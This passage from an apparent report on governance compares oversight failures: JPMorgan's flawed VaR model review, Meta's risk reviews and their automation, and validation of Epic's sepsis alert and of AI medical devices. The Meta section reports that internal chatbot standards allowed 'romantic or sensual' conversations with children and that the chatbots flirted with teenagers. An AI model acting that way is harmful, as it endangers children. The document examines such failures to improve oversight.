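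The error may not explain the whole fall in reported risk, although both come to about half. The task force could not say how much the error had lowered the VaR, because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument. Part of the fall was also intended, as the office had designed the new method to give lower figures than the old one. The task force also could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheet. If somebody introduced it after 30 January, no review before launch could have found it, but reviewers could have insisted that the office stop running the calculation by hand.

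The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model took effect, according to the Senate report. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank published a figure of $67 million for the first quarter as a whole and later restated it as $129 million under the old method. The bank had reported $60 million for the same quarter a year earlier, so its April 2012 results showed risk rising by about 12%, when under the old method it had more than doubled. The bank did not disclose the change of method in those results.

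Continued back-testing should have exposed a fault of this size within weeks, without anyone having to inspect the spreadsheet. Losses exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 5% of days, or three days in sixty. If a fault halves the VaR while real volatility stays the same, losses exceed it on about 20% of days under a normal distribution, or twelve in sixty.

But such a test depends on accurate daily losses, and those figures came from the traders. The Senate investigators found that in January the traders stopped valuing their positions at the middle of the range of market prices and began using more favourable points within it. By 16 March the difference had reached $432 million, according to a spreadsheet kept on the desk. A validator who compared the VaR with the reported losses would therefore have been using understated figures for both.

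### Finding the fault and paying for it

The Model Review Group found the errors only because mounting losses led the bank to review the portfolio in late April. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), in early May the bank discovered the errors and reinstated the old model. Dimon announced the loss and the change of model on 10 May. The bank took a little over three months from the model's first day of use to detect the errors. No customer, regulator or journalist found the spreadsheet error, although press reports in early April about the size of the London positions had added to the pressure on the bank to investigate.

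Several people had the authority to act sooner. The Model Review Group could have refused to approve the model. The head of the Chief Investment Office, the bank's chief risk officer or Dimon could have ordered the traders to cut their positions.

Managers also had other information about the risk, which makes it hard to blame the loss on the model. The Chief Investment Office measured its risk in several ways, and according to the Senate report, it breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Late in February, a bank-wide quantitative team used a different measure to estimate that the portfolio could lose about $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior market-risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was within 2% of the final loss, though this was partly luck, since a measure of extreme losses is not a forecast.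 Under the old VaR model, the office would have stayed over its limit all quarter, but managers might have raised the limit again, given how they treated the other breaches.

The halved VaR removed an obstacle to further trading while the portfolio was growing quickly. The portfolio's net size rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March, according to the Senate report. The head of the office told the traders to stop on 23 March, by which time they had built the positions that would produce most of the loss. The bank still had the old model and reinstated it easily in May, but doing so did not reverse three months of trading.

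The bank withstood the losses easily because of its other businesses rather than its risk controls. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports a record profit of $21.3 billion for 2012. According to the filing, the bank replaced the senior managers of the Chief Investment Office and took back as much pay as its rules allowed from those most immediately involved. The board cut Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. It held him ultimately responsible as chief executive but credited him with responding forcefully once he knew how serious the problem was. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay US and British regulators about $920 million and admitted breaking US securities law.

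This is more accountability than most oversight failures produce, but it came in response to the trading loss. The filing lists no consequence for anyone in the Model Review Group. A validator elsewhere who read it would have learned that bad validation leads to a reorganisation rather than the job losses that follow bad trading.

The reorganisation dealt with the weaknesses. The board recommended that its Risk Policy Committee receive more systematic reports on significant model risk and model approvals, and on how managers respond when a unit exceeds a limit. It gave the committee a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer. It also recommended adding people with risk expertise to internal audit and having the auditors examine the risk function more systematically.

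### The three lines under test

Critics of the three lines model had already made much of their case before 2012, and the JPMorgan losses gave them an unusually good example. Schuett collects the main objections, several from a 2015 paper on banks by Arndorfer and Minto. The London portfolio supports some of these objections better than others.

Arndorfer and Minto argue that people in the first line have usually had more to gain from profit than from caution. JPMorgan's traders fit this pattern. They wanted a lower VaR, had a say over the person calculating it, and pressured the people approving it. But the second line exists to counter such incentives, so they discredit the three-lines model only if the second line cannot stand up to the traders.

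The objection that second-line staff sit too close to the business, or know too little about it, therefore matters more. The Chief Investment Office got its own chief risk officer only in January 2012, the month of the breaches, and the Senate report says that person had little risk management experience. The office's finance chief had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief financial officer. The market-risk officer who dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate worked in the unit whose portfolio it concerned. The Model Review Group, by contrast, was separate from the unit and competent enough to spot the manual spreadsheets. It had the independence and most of the expertise that effective challenge requires, but lacked the standing, or perhaps the will, to make the traders wait.

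Having several layers of control may also leave everyone feeling that somebody else is responsible. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation, as saying that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This happened with the automation condition. The reviewers treated it as the office's job, the office's risk managers saw themselves as users, and the analyst had nobody to do the work. Naming one person responsible and setting a deadline in the approval document would probably have helped more than adding another layer of review.

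Zhivitskaya adds that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. The traders' valuations are the clearest example here, and the most worrying for other industries, because additional reviewers who relied on the same favourable figures would also have been reassured. The remedy is for the second line to collect some of its own evidence, such as prices from outside dealers.

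Internal audit performed somewhat better than these criticisms suggest. At the end of March 2012, about two months late, JPMorgan's auditors rated the London credit business "needs improvement" and correctly noted, among other things, that it used models the Model Review Group had never examined.

Arndorfer and Minto propose adding a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors working closely with internal audit. JPMorgan had a version of this too. Senate investigators found that the OCC, the bank's federal supervisor, received routine reports showing the January breaches and the sudden fall in VaR but did not follow up on them.

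Schuett accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but denies that they call the three lines model as a whole into question. He argues that people have improved it over the years and that its failures in past scandals are only weak evidence against it, because the firms involved may have implemented it badly. JPMorgan certainly implemented it badly, but a defender can say the same after any failure, since a firm in which all three lines had worked would not have failed in that way. Individual disasters therefore cannot show whether the model works, and Schuett, who found its effectiveness largely untested, does not base his argument on them.

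The evidence he finds covers only parts of the model. One survey covered 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Within the same company, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This comparison removes differences between companies, but it measures what managers believe, and they may well feel safer after an audit without being safer. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies found better financial performance where firms followed first-line and second-line practices more closely. But a business can be profitable without being safe, as the London traders' portfolio was for some years.

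### Evidence from many banks

The JPMorgan case may mislead on its own because successful validations rarely become public. A fairer test would compare many banks to find out whether those with stronger risk functions did better. Two well-known studies of US banks attempt this.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance), used public filings from 1995 to 2010 to score the risk functions of 74 large US bank holding companies. Their index gives a bank a higher score if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is an executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay is large relative to the chief executive's. A bank also scores higher if the board's risk committee includes independent directors with financial experience and meets often. Pay is a fair proxy for standing, which is hard to observe from outside and which JPMorgan's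 reviewers seem to have lacked.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by its tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Unlike VaR, this measure reflects how large the losses are on the worst days. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

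Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied how 372 US banks performed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They measured performance by share returns and by return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' capital. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly less badly than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual marks of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or went with worse results. The directors' general independence therefore seems to matter less than whether bad news about risk can reach them without passing through the chief executive. JPMorgan's board moved partly in this direction when it gave its risk committee a say over the chief risk officer's job.

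Neither study can show that the risk function caused the better results. Cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and make safer loans, in which case a reckless bank that copied the pay would gain nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes constant differences between banks, such as a long-standing conservative culture. This comparison can't separate changes that happen together. A new chief executive who wants less risk may promote the risk officer and shrink the trading desk in the same year, and the results of both changes will then appear as an effect of the index. Aebi and colleagues are less able to rule out other explanations because they studied a single crisis. Banks that did well in 2008 may have been those with few mortgage assets, regardless of whom the risk officer reported to.

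Measures taken from public filings also don't show what happens inside a unit. In January 2012 JPMorgan had a bank-wide chief risk officer and a board risk committee, both of which raise a bank's score on an index like this. The weakness was one level down, in an office whose risk staff were new or deferential.

The results only partly carry over to AI. Both studies measure outcomes for shareholders, so they would miss harm to customers, such as wrongly refused loans, that never affects the share price. Schuett doubts that findings from other industries would generalise, because AI companies concentrate on research and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader than those of most products. There are also too few frontier developers for anyone to repeat Ellul and Yerramilli's study on them.

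The evidence applies much better to a bank that uses AI in lending or trading, because the institution, the reporting lines and many of the losses are the same. For such a bank, the two studies give moderate support to embedded oversight, provided that the people doing it are senior enough to make others listen. They provide much less evidence about timing, because neither recorded whether a bank checked its models before or after it started using them. A well-paid chief risk officer who relied entirely on monitoring would have scored as highly as one who held up every launch. Schuett thinks AI companies should ask how to implement the three lines model effectively, rather than whether it is effective, since most of its value probably depends on the details. In JPMorgan's London case, the important detail was that a spreadsheet had not been automated.

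## Meta's internal risk reviews of products and chatbots

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It reviews changes to them before launch partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered it to. In 2012 the company, then named Facebook, settled with the FTC over its handling of personal information. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking that settlement, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much stricter terms. The FTC issued those terms in April 2020 in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

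Under the order, the company must carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that involves personal information. It must record the safeguards and whether it approved, conditionally approved or rejected the proposal. Changes that carry a material risk also need a fuller written report. The FTC's examples of such changes include completely new products and anything directed at minors. The report must list each known safeguard the company rejected and explain why, so an investigator can later see what the company knew it could have done.

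The FTC also gave the people who run the reviews some protection. Meta can remove its compliance officers only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years until 2040 and meets the committee each quarter, partly without managers present. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify that the company complies, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet. JPMorgan's model reviewers seem to have had much weaker backing.

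But the order covers only personal information. A chatbot that stores children's messages securely could pass a privacy review regardless of what it writes back to them. The order's provisions on reviews do not require a person to do the reviewing or the company to abide by a rejection. They require the company to adjust the programme as more efficient technology appears, which leaves room for automation.

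### Where a launch could wait

An edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* with figures to the end of 2023 describes a human review in which privacy experts from several departments assess a project and decide whether it needs changes before launch. If the product team disagrees, the dispute goes to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. A later technical review checks that the finished product contains the safeguards the experts asked for. Either review can therefore delay a launch. The technical review also addresses the weakness that let JPMorgan's model run for months subject to a condition nobody had enforced.

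Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) reports that the company delayed a grant programme for small businesses in Europe until it had validated the safeguards on their data. The company chose this example itself, and a single case doesn't show how often it delayed launches for such checks.

Meta counted about 1,200 reviews a month in the edition of its *Privacy progress update* with 2023 figures, and 1,400 in January 2025 (Meta, 2025). A later edition reports 1,800, or about 85 every working day, but by then Meta had folded privacy review into a broader risk review. That edition describes the entire company as the first line of defence, guided by a product risk and compliance organisation. Internal audit checks the programme and its controls.

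### The plan to automate 90% of reviews

In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US radio network NPR in May 2025 that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Internal documents they obtained describe the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements before launching. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides which.

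Previously, risk assessors had to approve a product before launch. The new review still takes place before release, but the first line now makes many of the decisions that the second line used to make.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the NPR report in an interview with the IAPP and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said the system applies rules written in advance by people, such as rules for deleting data, and sends anything it flags or the rules do not cover to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision,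 and said that youth protection and AI governance would be among the first areas to use them. The two accounts differ less about how the system works than about whether applying a prewritten rule counts as making a decision.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). By March 2026, an AI system was doing the first pass of risk review in most cases while experts checked its accuracy, and the company wanted manual work to be "the fallback — not the default" (Protti (2026), *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*).

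### What the questionnaire can miss

One argument for automation is that experts cannot think hard about each review when there are 85 a day. Protti says they often spent hours just gathering information and filling in intake forms. Automating the routine cases would give them more time for the difficult ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

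Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments became box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineers. It may judge them on both speed and privacy, but an engineer close to a deadline will probably feel more pressure to launch than to protect privacy.

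Whether automation helps depends on how many of the risky changes the questionnaire flags, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 90 of 1,800 monthly changes carry a serious risk, and that hurried reviewers who look at everything catch 70% of them, or 63. If a questionnaire sends only 180 changes to the same reviewers, they have ten times as long for each and catch 95% of the risky ones they see. If the questionnaire flags 80% of the risky changes, the reviewers receive 72 and catch about 68, which is more than before. If product teams answer optimistically and it flags only 60%, the reviewers receive 54 and catch about 51, so more risky changes reach users than before automation.

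With these figures, automation does better only if the questionnaire flags more than about 74% of the risky changes. Even perfect reviewers would lower that threshold only to 70%, so the extra time for hard cases helps but cannot make up for a questionnaire that misses them. The missed cases are also unlikely to be random, because a team will tend to leave out risks it has not noticed.

Auditing the automated decisions would be only a partial safeguard. At the 80% rate, 18 of the 1,620 changes that no person reviewed would be risky, and a random audit of 100 would miss all 18 in about one month out of three. An auditor who worked only from the completed questionnaires would also see only what the business had chosen to show, like the second line at JPMorgan.

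Meta has since partly met this objection. According to Protti's 2026 account, the AI system also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers write the code, so it no longer has to rely entirely on what the team reports. It also fills in some of the documentation, which saves time but may tempt a busy team to accept whatever it has written. The job cuts suggest that Meta used some of the saved time to lower costs rather than deepen reviews. But the cuts were small compared with the more than 3,000 people Meta counted as working mainly on privacy at the end of 2023.

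Automation seems reasonable for requirements that recur in the same form, such as deleting a user's data within a set period. Letting a product team decide whether a new product for teenagers needs human review is much harder to defend. Meta could require human review for a few categories and still keep most of the savings from automation.

### The chatbot standards

Meta staff approved the rules that caused the company's next controversy. On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. It permitted, among other things, "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

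The standards did forbid chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had evidently considered where to set the limit, so a drafting error seems unlikely, though not everyone who approved the 200 pages may have read those lines. Staff used to writing rules for users' posts may also have applied the same tolerance to the company's own product. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it.

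Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, which he said already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If the policies did prohibit this, Meta had one set of rules that banned the behaviour and another, for the people training its chatbots, under which a flirtatious reply to a child would have been marked as acceptable.

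Reuters exposed the rule in reporting that later contributed to a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers, so outsiders could see the behaviour before they saw the rule that allowed it. Reuters gives no date for the rule's approval, so it is impossible to say how long the fault lasted. Months before the Reuters report, a former Meta employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of each new product regularly found issues the company should have taken more seriously.

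Meta clearly could have acted sooner. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages on romance with children before the article appeared. But because staff had used the standards to train chatbots, deleting a passage would not by itself change how existing chatbots behaved. Meta then stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and limited which chatbot characters teenagers could use. A spokeswoman admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and said the new measures were temporary, according to The Decoder (2025).

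### Who answered for the standards

Senator Josh Hawley responded by opening an investigation on 15 August and demanding documents, PPC Land reported. In a letter to Meta published by his office, Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that he had first written to Zuckerberg on the subject in September 2023.

A year later, a New Mexico court went further in a case about harm to children on Meta's platforms generally. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered changes that included limits on how chatbots may interact with children (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). The combined $942 million is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. The changes would apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered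 new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A federal judge approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). A separate agreement in Texas brings the potential cost to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute (2026), *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*). The main federal lawsuit, which dates from 2023, accused Meta of designing addictive features and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent (Ortutay and Chan (2026), *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), and the settlement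 was not a penalty for the chatbot standards.

Meta has therefore paid heavily over the safety of minors, but it remains unclear who was responsible for this decision. Three departments and a chief ethicist approved the standards, and Stone did not explain in statements to Reuters which of them had made the error. The FTC's privacy order names responsible officers and requires the chief executive to certify the result, but those duties do not cover what a chatbot writes to a child.

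### A missing review and a wrong approval

Under the automation plan, a risky product might launch without review by anyone competent. People from the relevant departments did review the chatbot standards, but they approved a bad rule. An internal auditor can find a missing review by comparing the list of launches with the list of reviews. A wrong approval is harder to find because the paperwork is complete, so an auditor who checked only whether the right departments had approved the chatbot standards would have found no problem.

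More reviews of the same kind would not have helped, because each reviewer would have checked the chatbot against the standards and found that it complied. Someone had to question the standards themselves. For example, a tester could have opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked a child-safety specialist who had not seen the standards to read the chatbot's replies.

The chatbot standards also weaken the assumption that keeping people in the process is enough. Meta could fairly use this point to defend automation, but automation could make a wrong approval more damaging. In its later privacy update, Meta says that senior experts decide the difficult questions about new AI products and the company then turns their decisions into standing requirements. An automated system would keep applying a bad requirement that a person reviewing a product might notice and object to. EPIC, a privacy campaign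 group, similarly argues that AI cannot overcome flawed policies at Meta. The company could reduce this danger by giving each requirement an expiry date, after which someone who had not approved it would have to review it again.

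## A hospital sepsis alert and the recall of AI medical devices

Meta trained and released its chatbots and wrote the rules for them, so one company held most of the evidence about what went wrong. Hospitals mostly buy their AI. A vendor builds the model, a hospital starts using it, and a regulator may or may not have reviewed it first, so each can reasonably expect one of the others to check it.

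The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is organ failure brought on by the body's response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018 as part of its software. By 2021 it had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Researchers did not publish what they described as the first independent test until then.

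### How the alert reached staff

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts from a patient's record and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. One of those facts was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert and who would receive it. A nurse or doctor then had to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests or start treatment.

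A low threshold catches more patients with sepsis but sends staff to many who do not have it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the university published their test in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. To decide who had sepsis, they combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. They found sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

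Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or **AUC**. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documentation.

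At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in about 840 of them, or roughly one in eight. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, who made up 67% of all sepsis cases. Most of the patients it caught received timely antibiotics anyway, but 183 did not, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A score that rises because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics may look accurate in a test, but the doctor learns nothing new from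 it. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis had little clinical use.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had picked a threshold suited to a rapid response team rather than to ward doctors and nurses. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it does not affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed at least as many patients with sepsis.

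Epic also said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in real time. An earlier warning could have mattered a great deal to them. Whether that benefit justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much time staff have and whether they still take alerts seriously when about seven in eight are false.

Poor results were not limited to Michigan. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first version, covering more than 900,000 patients, and got an AUC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the same formula was nearly useless at one hospital and moderately helpful at another.

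### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022 that addressed much of the criticism. It replaced the formula with a large set of decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and let each hospital train the model on data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the sepsis prediction model on the same patients at four US health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

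| Test | Version | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

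The second version ranks patients much better, and Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range outside researchers found. But at least about three-quarters of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. For warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. It also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before they had a usable score.

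Wong and colleagues also found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with the same software. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's validation, even of the same product.

The Mass General Brigham test is a good example of embedded oversight in a hospital. The group trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it silently for over five months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it. The software stored a score every 15 minutes but showed none to clinicians.

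The silent test also showed that a single overall AUC can be misleading. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits in the study were by people the emergency department sent home, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Ranking these people low helps a model get a high AUC, but doctors need more help with the patients they admit.

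None of this shows that the alert saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

### Vendor, hospital and regulator

Epic reviewed the first version of its sepsis alert before release, using data from 405,000 patient encounters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, had not cleared it. Hospitals could have tested the alert on their own patients before switching it on, but Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install such tools without this testing. US bank regulators, by contrast, advise banks to validate the models they buy as well as their own.

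Employees of a customer found the fault and published their findings about three years after the model's release. Nurses had noticed part of the problem sooner. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

The pause shows that a hospital could stop the alert quickly, but only for itself, and nothing obliged it to warn other hospitals. Epic could have reached every customer at once, but it had less direct knowledge of how the alerts performed on each ward.

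This arrangement made it easy for Epic and the hospitals to pass accountability to each other. Epic said each health system needed to set its own thresholds, and a hospital could reply that it had relied on Epic's accuracy figures. Epic also said customers could see the full formula and its accuracy measurements, which weakens the hospitals' excuse. But those measurements rested on the definition of sepsis that Singh criticised. There is no clear sign that Epic or any hospital faced a penalty.

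In an editorial published with the Michigan study and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models. They expected that as models became more complex, local testing would no longer work and more of the responsibility would shift to developers.

Besides complexity, small hospitals face the problem of having too few sepsis cases to test a model precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham test had 102 cases between them, or about 50 each, in over five months. If a model catches 60% of 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell a good model from a mediocre one. A vendor or regulator could pool results from many small hospitals. Large systems have enough patients to test the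 model themselves, so they have little excuse for leaving that to Epic.

Organisations were slow to replace the original version. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original, according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. Michigan's own hospital used the original for its alerts until it switched in November 2024. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, and even a mediocre tool can be hard to switch off once staff have built their routines around it.

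### How many hospitals test what they buy

More hospitals now test their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals for the federal health technology office. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records, and 80% of those hospitals got at least some of it from their records vendor. Hospitals also reported whether they had evaluated their models on their own data.

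| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Any models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The middle column is more useful, because the first includes even a hospital that tested one model out of twenty. The middle column's figures have risen since 2023, when they were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

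The last column is more worrying. About 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, but five times as many did not know. The hospitals had asked whoever knew most about their health technology, usually the chief information officer, to answer. If that person can't say whether anyone has tested the models, the board probably can't either. The real shares may be lower than the survey's figures, since only 51% of hospitals responded and those with something to report may have been keener to do so.

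Chang and colleagues compare hospital governance to the three lines model in finance, because 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating AI. The bodies named most often were a dedicated AI committee (66%) and department leaders (60%). But a department head who wanted the tool is part of the first line, so naming them adds no independent check. A quarter of hospitals named four accountable bodies, and each may leave the work to the others, as at JPMorgan.

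Testing was also less common among hospitals with the fewest resources, including small, rural and independent ones. An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, probably because both jobs need the same skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that rely most on a vendor's figures are therefore often the least able to check them. The testing questions covered only predictive AI, but generative AI was more widespread than it by the 2025 survey, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

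### Recalls of AI devices

Products that the FDA regulates as medical devices have a fuller public record. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not require the manufacturer to test the product on patients first. If a fault emerges later, the manufacturer may recall the device, either by correcting it, for example with a software fix, or by removing it from use.

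Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

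Early recalls suggest the faults were there at launch and a longer test might have caught some of them. They also mean somebody was paying attention after launch, and a fault does less harm if the manufacturer corrects it in the first year than if it goes uncorrected for five.

Lee and colleagues then asked whether devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that these devices had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this ratio would imply that about 8% of the others were too.

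### Whether missing validation predicts recalls

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have since examined the link with a different method and got a weaker result. Their paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, covers 903 devices, 43 of them recalled. Its raw figures look much like those of Lee and colleagues. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents did not make clear whether a study existed.

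Most of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. Where information about a study was missing, the rate of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. They still counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability, a looser standard than most medical studies use.

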